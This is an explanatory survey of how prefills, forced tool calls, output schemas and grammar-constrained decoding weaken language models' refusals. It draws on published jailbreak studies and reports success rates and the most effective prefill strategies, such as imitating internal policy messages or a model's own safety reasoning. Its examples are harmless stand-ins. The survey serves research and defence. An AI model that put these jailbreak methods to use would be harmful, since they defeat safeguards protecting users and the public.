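# Attacks that control the format of an AI agent's output

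## What can a caller control about a model's output?

A language model is a program that continues text. Programmers who build on one usually need output that other software can read, so the companies and open-source projects that serve models offer *format controls*. These features let the caller fix part of the form or wording of the output. There are four main kinds. A *prefill* supplies the opening words of the model's reply. A *forced tool call* makes the model call a function instead of answering in prose. An *output schema* lists the fields and values that an output must contain, and a *grammar* is a set of rules that defines every permitted output.

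Developers also train most commercial models to refuse harmful requests. A refusal is ordinary text, often a short apology at the start of the reply, so a format control can prevent the model from writing one, whether or not the caller intends this.

### Tokens and chat templates

A model's input and output consist of *tokens*, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary, such as words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for gpt-oss, a pair of models anyone can download and run.

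For a sequence of tokens x₁ … xₙ, the model computes a score zᵢ, known as a logit, for every token i that could come next. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, write the conversion of these scores into probabilities as

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more predictable when low and more random when high. The serving software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. It stops when the model produces an end marker or the output reaches a length limit. In ordinary generation the software never goes back to change a token. Nor does the sequence record who wrote what: the calculation treats a token that the caller placed in the reply exactly like one that the model generated a moment earlier.

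Chat models also "continue a sequence of tokens", as Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains. A *chat template* turns a list of messages into that sequence. Each message has a role: system for directions on how the model should behave, user for the person's messages, and assistant for the model's replies. The template marks the boundaries with special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved vocabulary entries with a structural rather than a linguistic meaning. These tokens differ between models, even models fine-tuned from the same base, and a model performs far worse with the wrong ones. The template usually ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering.

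### A weather lookup as text

Software turns a model into an agent by giving it tools. In the running example of OpenAI's *Function calling*, an application sends the model a question about the weather in Paris and the definition of a function, get_weather, that takes a location. The model returns a call to get_weather with Paris as the location. The application runs the function and sends back the result, 25°C, and the model writes its answer in prose. The model only writes a request, which the application may carry out by contacting the weather service.

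A tool call is a string of tokens, like the rest of a model's output. In the gpt-oss format, every message carries a channel label, which is "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for tool calls, or "final" for answers to the user. Developers discussing the template on Hugging Face reproduced the full string for one tool call, a lookup in San Francisco. Its parts appear below in order, with the markers described in words.

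| Part of the string | In the example | What can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, and any remark to the user | A note that the model needs get_weather | A prefill can supply it; a forced tool call can suppress it |
| Message header | A marker, the assistant role, the commentary channel and get_weather as recipient | The template supplies the role; a forced tool call fixes the recipient |
| Content type | A marker and the word "json" | The serving software |
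| Field name | location | An output schema |
| Value | San Francisco | Normally nothing; a schema can limit it to a list |
| End of call | A closing marker | The model writes it and the software stops there |

One participant in that discussion noticed that a configuration file left the closing marker off the list of tokens that end generation. The model finished its call and kept writing.

### The four format controls

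A caller who prefills a reply writes the beginning of the assistant's turn and leaves out the tokens that would close it, so the model continues that message. Callers commonly do this to control formatting. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, written for older Claude models, recommended prefilling an opening brace to make the model skip its preamble and output structured data, and prefilling a character's name to keep it in a role. Claude models from version 4.6 on do not accept prefills, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). For models that reason in writing before they answer, Hugging Face notes that prefilling the answer closes the reasoning block before generation begins, so the model cannot reason there first, while prefilling the reasoning leaves the block open.

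A caller can set how much choice the model has in calling tools. Providers use different names for this setting but offer much the same options, as *The Dark Side of Function Calling* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) and Anthropic's *Define tools* show.

| Setting | Effect | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The model may answer in text or call tools | auto | auto | AUTO |
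| Required | The model must call at least one tool | required | any | ANY |
| Named tool | The model must call the tool that the caller names | function | tool | ANY, with one allowed function |
| None | The model cannot call tools | none | none | NONE |

The required and named-tool settings force the model to call a tool, which suits a program that cannot use a prose answer. Some programmers force a call only to get data back in a fixed shape. Simon Willison, a software developer, has defined a function for this purpose that he never intended to run. Anthropic explains that its API forces a call by prefilling the assistant's message, so the model writes no explanation before the call, even if the user explicitly asks for one. With the required setting on Amazon's model-hosting service, "no text is generated", according to AWS's *ToolChoice*. Some recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1,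 reject forced calls, according to Anthropic's release notes.

An output schema gives the caller finer control. Callers usually write one in JSON Schema, a notation for describing structured data. OpenAI's definition of get_weather requires two fields and allows no others: location, which can be any string, and units, which must be either celsius or fahrenheit. A schema can govern the arguments of a tool call or a reply to the user. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* recommends using one for the reply when there is no tool to connect.

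A model can follow a schema just because its training taught it to, but that fails some of the time. Providers get a guarantee from *constrained decoding*. At each step, software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output and sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity. If A is the set of tokens that remain, the new probability of a token in A is

p′(i) = p(i) / Σⱼ∈A p(j)

and every token outside A has probability zero. Once the output reaches the units field, nothing can follow except the beginning of "celsius" or "fahrenheit", however strongly the model favoured something else. A list with a single entry would leave no choice at all. The location field is different, since any string satisfies it, including an apology. Providers can also build in an exit. When it launched the feature, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* that the model could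 still refuse an unsafe request, and that the API would return the refusal in a separate field where software could detect it.

Lists of choices, text patterns and JSON schemas are all special cases of grammars. Zhang and colleagues give the example of simple arithmetic, where an expression is either a number or an existing expression followed by a plus sign and a number, so 7+3+5 is valid and a sentence is not. A grammar for a programming language can ensure that generated code at least parses. OpenAI accepts grammars from callers for the input to custom tools, and its guide includes one that allows only dates and times in a set format. The guide also warns that a badly designed grammar can cause a model to produce long, repetitive output that follows the rules but makes no sense. A constraint can also apply to only part of a reply. *Structural Tag Usage*, from the documentation for the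 open-source constrained decoding library XGrammar, shows a set-up in which the model writes freely until it opens a get_weather call, which must then follow a schema.

### Who the attacker is

The *API customer* sends requests directly to the provider and can set everything the provider exposes: the messages, the tools, the tool-choice setting, the schema and, where the provider allows it, the opening of the reply. Only someone who runs the model on their own hardware has more control.

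The *end user* of a finished application usually has far less control. When someone asks a travel app whether it will rain in Paris, the app's code decides which tools to offer and whether to require the model to call one. The end user can change only the content of their own message, unless the developer passes those settings through or copies user text into a schema.

A *third party* can attack a customer by supplying tool definitions that the customer's application loads, for instance through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The third party writes the tools' names, descriptions and argument schemas. OpenAI injects these definitions into the system message, and Anthropic puts them in a system prompt before the developer's own instructions. This placement matters because model developers train models to give some roles more weight than others.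 OpenAI, for example, trained gpt-oss to rank system and developer messages above the user's. The third party does not normally control the tool-choice setting, so it can describe a tool but cannot force the model to call it.

Wu and colleagues, whose experiments attack tool calls, and Zhang and colleagues, whose experiments attack schemas, both assume that the attacker is the API customer. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker defines the function, marks its argument as mandatory and forces the call. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker sends the schema with the request. Zhang and colleagues point out that a service component often supplies the schema in agent systems, which makes a third-party attack plausible, but their experiments don't test this. The success rates in both papers therefore measure what a customer can extract from a model, and are weak evidence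 of what a third party could do to someone else's application.

### Attack success rate

Researchers report the results of these experiments as an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests for which a judge rules that the model gave harmful help. The judge may be a person, a simple search for certain phrases, or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of these rates are unsound because the experiments differ in the number of tries, the test requests and the judge's errors.

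The number of attempts makes the biggest difference. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% at p = 0.01 and K = 392. An earlier study reported success rates of 89% for its own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for a rival, but it used the highest-scoring of 392 outputs per request for its own attack and a single output for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature. They counted a request as a success if any of its 50 attempts succeeded, and the success rate was 83%.

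The same effect appears in work on format control. Wu and colleagues succeeded on 58% of requests against Gemini 1.5 Pro with one version of their function per request, and on 86% with up to five. If every try had an independent 58% chance of success, five tries would have succeeded on about 99% of requests, so the failures probably cluster on particular requests. The test set had only 50 requests, so each one counts for two percentage points.

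Test sets can also contain requests that are not harmful. In one collection of 160, Chouldechova and colleagues found a question asking for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the collection's ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Success on such harmless requests does not show that an attack can make a model produce harmful output.

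Judges make mistakes in both directions. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Take two models that both give harmful help on exactly half of the requests. A judge that catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the first model reports 46%. If the same judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second, it reports 60%. Its overall accuracy is 80% in both cases, yet the second model looks much less safe.

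Format controls could make this worse, because they change the features that crude judges look for. A judge that searches for stock refusal phrases may find none in a reply whose opening the attacker wrote, even if the rest of the reply is useless. The most trustworthy comparisons come from a single experiment that uses the same requests, the same number of tries and a judge whose errors the researchers have checked separately with the format control on and off.

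## Why does fixing the form of a reply weaken refusal?

Format controls can weaken refusal through three mechanisms. In *conditioning*, the model continues an opening that the caller chose, and a refusal no longer fits what comes before it. In *exclusion*, software forbids every token that would lead to a refusal, however likely the model was to refuse. In *unfamiliar form*, the model learned to refuse in ordinary prose, so it refuses less when the request or the expected answer takes another form, even though the software forces nothing. One attack can use all three. The difference matters for defence because training cannot make a model write a token that the software forbids.

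### Conditioning

A model generates each token from the request and the reply so far. If x is the request and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the reply, the next token follows the distribution

p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

With a prefill, the caller chooses the first k tokens, s₁ … sₖ, and the model starts from

p(yₖ₊₁ | x, s₁ … sₖ)

Suppose developers have trained a model to refuse questions about the weather in Paris, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic. The model normally opens its reply with an apology. If the caller prefills the reply with "The weather in Paris today is", the request and the model's weights stay the same, but an apology would be a strange way to finish the sentence.

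The probability of a complete forbidden answer h = h₁ … hₙ is a product with one factor per token:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂ | x, h₁) × … × p(hₙ | x, h₁ … hₙ₋₁)

Training can make this product tiny by shrinking the first factor alone. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, where the first factor is 0 and the rest multiply to 1. A caller who supplies the first token to such a model always gets the answer, even though the model never gives it on its own.

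Qi and colleagues argue that real models come close to this. Safety training, they say, mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply, a problem they call *shallow safety alignment*. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then prefilled the replies of the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, with similar openings. The share of harmful outputs fell from 68.6% without a prefill to 16.4% with "I cannot" and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma 7B, the longer phrase lowered the share from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model trained only on ordinary text already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can get most of its effect by teaching the opening.

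To check whether training really takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models token by token along a set of harmful answers. At each position k they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

Dₖ = Σᵢ p_aligned(i | x, h₁ … hₖ₋₁) × log [ p_aligned(i | x, h₁ … hₖ₋₁) / p_base(i | x, h₁ … hₖ₋₁) ]

For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. As one would expect from this, prefilling the first five tokens of a harmful answer led Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce harmful output for 42.1% of requests. Prefilling forty tokens raised that only to 57.0%, so most of the effect came from the first five.

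Qi and colleagues attribute the fact that training stops there to the training data. People who write example replies do not write harmful openings that turn into refusals halfway through. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own outputs, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets no penalty for what it would have written next.

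*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason why refusal training affects the opening of a reply more than the rest. Training on an example refusal minimises −log p for each token, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The derivative with respect to the token's own logit is p − 1. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already predicts the next words well, so p is high, the derivative is small, and training on the later tokens changes the model little. The proof assumes that p approaches 1. In the paper's measurements on two Llama base models, p rose sharply after the opening but settled at around 0.5, where the derivative is still half its maximum size. The argument therefore doesn't explain why training would affect only the opening.

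Lyu and colleagues also show that the position of the forced text matters less than the word "shallow" suggests. They inserted a short harmful span at a random point inside a refusal and let the model continue. The model often continued the harmful text, even after a long stretch of refusal. An output schema can also force text partway through a reply, because a field with a single permitted value works like a prefill wherever it appears.

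Newer models have the same weakness, as the larger prefill tests in the next section show, even though they still represent internally whether a reply is harmful. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) interrupted replies at various depths and inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations at those tokens separated harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. In well-aligned models, inserting the tokens was often enough to bring back a refusal. During ordinary generation, however, the internal representation of harm has little effect on the next token.

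### Exclusion

Constrained decoding does not need to make refusal unlikely, because it can make it impossible. The masking and rescaling described earlier apply to the words of a refusal as much as to any other invalid text. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, state the condition under which this removes refusal altogether. If R is the set of all refusals and L(G) the set of outputs that a grammar G permits, then

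R ∩ L(G) = ∅ implies Pr(refusal) = 0

Suppose a model has learned to refuse requests for a program that looks up the weather in Paris, and has only three possible outputs: a refusal in prose, a program that does what the caller asked, and an empty program. A grammar that permits only code removes the refusal, which had a probability of 0.95. The software then divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.05, so that they add up to 1.

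| Output | No constraint | Code only | Code only, empty program forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in prose | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Program that complies | 0.03 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Empty program | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0 |

The constraint does not change the relative probabilities of the outputs it allows, so compliance is still one and a half times as likely as the empty program. Suppose developers train the model harder, until it refuses with probability 0.999, complies with probability 0.0006 and writes the empty program with probability 0.0004. Compliance is now fifty times rarer without the constraint, but its probability is still 0.6 with it. Training helps here only if it changes the relative probabilities of the outputs still allowed, which is why Zhang, Lu and Li found that extra training on prose refusals did little once they enforced a Python grammar.

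Their experiments also produced a real version of the empty program. Under a Python grammar, GPT-5 often answered malicious requests with "pass", a statement that does nothing. When the researchers forbade that statement, the attack success rate on one test set rose from 55% to 70%. The rate did not reach 100% because a real model can still write many other harmless programs.

The toy case simplifies in another way, because it treats each output as a single choice while the software works one token at a time. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates the difference with strings of five binary digits. The grammar allows any string that starts with 1, but a string that starts with 0 may contain only zeros, which leaves 17 valid strings. If the model considers all strings equally likely, each valid one should get probability 1/17. Token-by-token masking leaves the first digit an even choice,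 so 00000 comes out half the time and each of the others 1/32 of the time. As *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains, a correct calculation would weight each token v by the chance that the model goes on to complete a valid output:

p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, valid) ∝ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) × Pr(valid ending | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, v)

Ordinary constrained decoding leaves out the last term, which can interrupt a refusal partway through. The letter I is a legal variable name in Python, so the grammar allows the first word of "I cannot" but not the second. The model then has to continue with code, and the toy probabilities can't be used to predict what kind of code it will write. The figure of 0.6 is exact only if the three outputs already differ at the first token.

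Many real constraints do not fully meet Zhang, Lu and Li's condition. The model can still refuse in a Python comment or in a free-text field, such as the location in the weather lookup. In the field, though, it must first write an opening brace and a field name, and by then conditioning also affects what it writes. Nor can the model stop early, because the grammar masks the token that ends the reply until the output is complete, as Zhang and colleagues note in their work on schema attacks.

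### Unfamiliar form

A change of form can weaken refusal even when the caller fixes no tokens and the software masks none. *StructTransform* (Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues, 2025) used one language model, DeepSeek V3, to rewrite 159 harmful requests as JSON schemas or as queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. The rewritten requests went to other models as ordinary messages, so those models were free to refuse. In a harmless example, an attacker who wanted to know the weather in Paris would write a query that selects the temperature for Paris from a weather table, then ask the model what the query returns. The table gives the attack success rates.

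| Model | Plain request | JSON | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.6% | 83.7% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 7.5% | 78.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 62.3% | 96.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6% | 17.0% | 88.7% |

These figures overstate the effect, because Yoosuf and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts for each rewritten request and only one for each plain request. The refusal rates in the study are a fairer guide, since they count every prompt separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 99.4% of plain prompts, 81.0% of JSON prompts and 7.9% of SQL prompts, a gap too large for the extra attempts to explain.

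The researchers suggest that JSON did worse against Claude because collections of known attacks already include it, so safety training probably covered it. If so, refusal learned in one form does not carry over reliably to another. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Yoosuf and colleagues also tried two notations that language models had invented for the purpose, so safety training could not have covered them. Used on their own against Claude, these succeeded on 9% and 23% of requests, far below SQL. The other strong performer, at 82%, was Cypher, which is also a query language. Perhaps a query leads the model to expect rows of data as the answer, rather than a refusal.

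StructTransform is also limited as evidence about format controls because it changes the form of the request, while a caller who sets an output schema can leave the request in plain prose. Experiments on tools come closer, because they keep the request the same and change what surrounds it. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests under several sets of instructions. A system prompt that encouraged tool use, with no tools present, made little difference. Refusals fell in all eight models when the prompt included tool definitions but told the model to reply in conversation, and fell further when it told the model to make a call. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of requests in plain conversation, 55% with the tools visible and 10% when told to call them. For Gemma 4 12B,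 the figures were 94%, 87% and 78%. The researchers used a judge model to score the conversations without tools and searched for tool calls in the rest, so the change of measure may account for part of the first drop.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, tested whether notation matters by describing the same tools either as JSON schemas or as plain text. They examined the *refusal direction*, a pattern in the model's internal activations that tends to be stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. They measured the chance that a random harmful request scores higher on this pattern than a random harmless one, where 0.5 would be guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B, this chance was 0.927 in chat, 0.740 with schemas and 0.885 with the same information in plain text. Replacing the meaningful words in the schemas with nonsense raised it only to 0.776, so most of the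 drop came from the notation rather than from what the tools do.

Pan and colleagues also subtracted from the model's activations the average change that schema notation causes on harmful requests. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, though subtracting a larger amount mostly produced garbled output. The rise in refusals is good evidence that the notation causes some of the failures, at least in that model, but probably not all of them. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examined harmful requests that five models refused in chat. When tools were available, between 10% and 52% of these requests led to unsafe calls. Restoring the refusal signal to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of these calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

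A tool schema is familiar to a model trained extensively to call tools. Pan and colleagues suggest that this training weakens refusal because it teaches the model to act whenever it sees a schema. On this view, a form is dangerous if the model's training included examples of complying in it but few of refusing. That would also fit the results for SQL and the invented notations, since models see many queries with answers and have never seen an invented notation.

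### Telling the mechanisms apart

In a case study in their schema paper, Zhang and colleagues show refusal weakening in stages. They examined the probabilities that phi-3.5-moe, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, assigned to the opening tokens of its reply. They sorted these tokens into refusals, safe replies and harmful replies.

| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct request | Refusal has a probability near 100% |
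| Affirmative opening | Little change |
| JSON format | Probability of refusal falls by about half |
| Schema field that contains the harmful request | Direct refusals vanish, but safe replies remain likely |
| The same, with an added system prompt | Harmful replies become the most likely |
| Harmful text from a weaker model, fixed in the schema | The five most likely continuations are all harmful |

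The weak effect of the affirmative opening is surprising after Qi and colleagues' results. However, their prefills were the first words of harmful answers, which constrain what follows much more than a general expression of willingness does. Phi-3.5-moe may also have been trained to resist this familiar trick. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether they put the opening in the reply itself or asked for it in the prompt, and only the first, a prefill, would directly test conditioning.

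Results from one small model show that a change of format can halve the probability of refusal, and that an affirmative opening does not always work. They don't show how common either result is, or how large the effect would be in a frontier model with different safety training. Even when a harmful opening is likely, the model may not go on to give a useful harmful answer. It is also unclear why refusals dropped in the JSON step, because three things could have contributed: the request for JSON changes the form of the answer, the opening brace acts as a short prefill, and the enforced schema removes any reply that starts in prose.

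An experiment that added these changes one at a time, with the same requests and the same model, could separate them.

| Condition | What a fall in refusals from the row above would indicate |
|---|---|
| Plain request, free reply | (starting point) |
| The prompt asks for JSON, but the software enforces nothing | Unfamiliar form |
| The caller also prefills the opening brace and first field name | Conditioning |
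| The software enforces a schema that includes a refusal option | A side effect of enforcement |
| The software enforces a schema with no refusal option | Exclusion |

If a model's logits are visible, researchers could also record the probability of refusal at each step before the software applies the mask. If that probability stays near 0.95 while the output complies, the cause is exclusion. If it starts high and falls sharply after the first few forced tokens, the cause is conditioning. If it is already low at the first token, before the caller has fixed anything, the form alone has weakened refusal.

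Researchers have made part of this comparison for accuracy, but not for refusal. *The Format Tax* (2026) separated the effect of asking for structured output from that of enforcing it, and found that asking caused most of the loss in accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite on three other set-ups. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. If refusal varies as much between models, an experiment on any single model, including phi-3.5-moe, will reveal little about which mechanism matters most in others.

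## How well does prefilling a reply work?

Many open-weight models refuse almost every harmful request made directly, but give harmful help on more than 90% of the same requests after a well-chosen prefill. A few models resist much better. Published success rates range from 0% to over 99%, partly because models differ and partly because researchers count successes differently.

Prefilling developed from prefix injection, described by Wei and colleagues in 2023, in which the user's prompt asks the model to start its answer with an agreement. The same year, Vega and colleagues wrote the agreement into the reply themselves, which they called a priming attack, and it worked on early open-weight models. *AdaPPA* (2024) opened the reply with safe text and then shifted to harmful content, and in 2025 Li and colleagues used a second language model to refine the prefills. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine,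 whose own study is much larger, point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) that most of these studies covered only a few models and strategies.

### Fifty models and 115 prefills per request

Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, tested 50 open-weight models from six developers, including Meta's Llama 3 and 4, Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. Their main test set was ClearHarm, which contains 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its compilers chose only unambiguously harmful requests, so an attack can't be counted as successful because a model answered an innocent one.

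The researchers defined 23 strategies, or kinds of prefill, and prepared five variants of each, for a total of 115 prefills per request. A version of Google's Gemma 3 with its refusals removed wrote most of them, so an attacker would not need to write anything by hand. None of the 23 strategies imitated the habits of a particular target model.

Two guard models scored the replies. One, gpt-oss-safeguard, rated from 0 to 5 how much each reply would help with the harmful task, and the researchers converted this rating to a score between 0 and 1. The other, Qwen3Guard, labelled each reply harmful or harmless, which counted as 1 or 0. An attempt counted as a success only if the lower of the two scores was at least 0.8. Neither model received the prefill, so the attacker's own words could not count as harmful output.

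Let S(r, a) be 1 if at least one of the five variants of strategy a succeeded on request r, and 0 otherwise. With N requests, the two main measures are

best-strategy rate = maxₐ (1/N) Σᵣ S(r, a)

any-strategy rate = (1/N) Σᵣ maxₐ S(r, a)

The best-strategy rate is the share of requests that succeed when an attacker uses the single most effective strategy for all of them, while the any-strategy rate is the share that succeed when the attacker tries all 23 strategies on each one. Suppose a model refuses to discuss the weather in Paris or in Rome. If one strategy works only for Paris, another works only for Rome, and the rest fail, the best-strategy rate is 50% and the any-strategy rate is 100%.

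For a fair baseline, the researchers also sent each request 115 times with no prefill, sorted the replies into 23 groups of five, and computed the same two measures. Some models gave harmful help without a prefill if the attacker repeated the request enough times. The May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 did so at least once on 83% of requests, and most of the Llama models also had high rates. Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models refused most consistently.

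The best single prefill strategy succeeded on 74% of requests for Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next Instruct, which answers without a reasoning stage. The gpt-oss result depends on an extra step that skips the model's reasoning. For nearly all models, close to 100% of requests succeeded with at least one strategy. The exception among the large recent models was Qwen3-Next Thinking, the reasoning version, where the best strategy succeeded on about 32% of requests and 75% succeeded with at least one strategy.

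### How many attempts inflate the result

Repeated attempts inflate the any-strategy rate. Even if each prefill had only an independent 4% chance of working, the rate over 115 attempts would be 99%, so a rate near 100% is weak evidence of how well any one prefill works.

Judging errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a hundred, then over 115 independent replies it would report at least one success on 69% of the requests the model never helped with. Requiring two judges to agree makes this less likely, and the low baseline rates of models such as Kimi-K2-Thinking suggest that the pair rarely mistake a plain refusal for help. But replies to prefilled requests are harder to judge than plain refusals, because they are often long and may sound cooperative while containing nothing useful. Struppek and colleagues checked some replies by hand and found a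 few errors in both directions, which they don't think affect the overall trends.

An attacker who does not already know the answer to a technical question may be unable to tell which of 115 replies is correct. The researchers did not check the facts in the harmful replies, because that requires sensitive expertise. They expect most to be largely correct, since the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions.

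The best-strategy rate is therefore the better guide to what one attack can do, although it also allows five attempts per request, and the best strategy is chosen after the results are known. With 179 requests, a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of almost four percentage points, so choosing the highest of 23 rates could add a few points by luck. That is small compared with a rise from near zero to 90%.

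### Which openings work

On average across six recent models, prefilling the reply with a generic agreement succeeded on only 19.6% of requests, compared with 47.1% when the agreement named the request. The low rate for generic agreements fits the earlier case study of phi-3.5-moe, in which an affirmative opening also had little effect.

The three best strategies did more than agree.

| Class of prefill | Average success over six models |
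|---|---|
| Imitates an internal system message or policy | 73.7% |
| Cites invented scholarly work on the topic | 67.5% |
| Begins a sequence of instructions for the model to continue | 67.3% |
| Agrees and names the request | 47.1% |
| Agrees in general terms | 19.6% |

Prefills that broke up the text, for example by reversing it or scattering emojis through it, did badly. Some strategies suited particular models. For instance, switching to another language worked well on gpt-oss and Kimi-K2-Thinking.

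Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, found that even trivial differences between prefills can matter. They tested three prefills, all built mechanically from the request, on three small open-weight models, using 100 requests from AdvBench, an older and widely used test set. On Qwen3-8B, the standard agreement succeeded on 61% of requests, while a version that differed only in its ending succeeded on 98%. The same change did not raise the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that a model may reject an opening that is too unlike its usual style, and note that none of the three models naturally starts a reply with the standard agreement's first word. A developer who tests a model against only that phrase could easily overestimate its safety.

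Larger models were no safer in the FAR.AI study. The any-strategy rate was roughly the same across sizes within each model family, except that the larger reasoning models in one Qwen3 series were more vulnerable than the smaller ones. Because nearly every model scored close to 100%, the rate cannot show whether larger models resist a typical prefill better than smaller ones, but it does show that size alone does not protect a model from an attacker with many prefills to try.

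### Reasoning models

A model that reasons before it answers may recover from a bad opening, but an attacker may also be able to write the opening of the reasoning. For most reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning. In successful attacks, the model typically wrote the harmful content in its reasoning, often as step-by-step instructions or working code, and then refused in its final answer.

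The researchers counted these cases as successes. That is right for someone who runs the model on their own hardware and can read everything it writes. On a hosted service that hides the reasoning, the attacker would see only the refusal.

Another version of the attack closed the reasoning stage immediately, so the prefill became the start of the answer. On older models this was about as successful, though the replies were often less detailed. Newer Qwen models mostly ignored the end-of-reasoning marker and reasoned anyway.

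OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b behaved differently from the rest. When the attacker wrote the opening of its reasoning, the model usually noted briefly that the request was not allowed and then refused. When the attacker left the reasoning stage empty instead, the model skipped that check.

| What the attacker supplied to gpt-oss-120b | Measure | Success | Average length of harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
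| Opening of the reasoning | Any of 23 strategies | 25% | Not given |
| Empty reasoning and the opening of the answer | Any of 23 strategies | At least 99% | 1,754 tokens |
| Reasoning that imitates the model's own safety check | One tailored strategy | 92.2% | 2,912 tokens |

Both gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next Thinking are much worse at resisting prefills that resemble their own reasoning than prefills that don't. Against gpt-oss, all 23 general strategies together had only a 25% success rate through the reasoning stage, but a single prefill modelled on the way it normally assesses requests reached 92.2%. The researchers report that this prefill took little effort to write. Against Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored prefill raised success from about 32% to 54.8%, and ending the reasoning early after that prefill raised it to 83.8%.

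In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) separated the effect of planted reasoning from that of a planted answer, which Struppek and colleagues had not done. They used 100 AdvBench requests and three hosted models. The answer began with no planted text, a generic agreement, or an agreement that named the request, and they tested each option with and without a passage of harmful reasoning written by an uncensored model. DeepSeek's interface has a field for reasoning. The other two do not, so for those the researchers put an imitation reasoning block at the start of the reply. They tried each combination once per request.

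| Opening of the answer | Planted reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Generic agreement | No | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| Agreement naming the request | No | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| None | Yes | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Generic agreement | Yes | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Agreement naming the request | Yes | 97% | 76% | 0% |

Planted reasoning did nothing on its own but made the other prefills considerably stronger on the two vulnerable models. Brůna and colleagues explain this by where the planted text stops. The reasoning ends with a complete sentence, so the model could plausibly continue in many ways, including with a refusal, whereas the agreements stop mid-sentence and the model has to finish the sentence.

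That explanation also fits the FAR.AI results, where models that had just written harmful reasoning often still refused once the answer began. A model seems able to return to refusing at the start of its answer, whatever the reasoning before it contains, unless the attacker has written the start of the answer too.

A model can also refuse after it has begun to comply. With the generic agreement alone, DeepSeek V4 Flash produced some harmful text and then stopped on another 22% of requests, which the researchers did not count as successes. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis saw the same behavior in Gemma 7B, the most resistant of their three models. It often began to comply and then broke off to refuse, sometimes incoherently.

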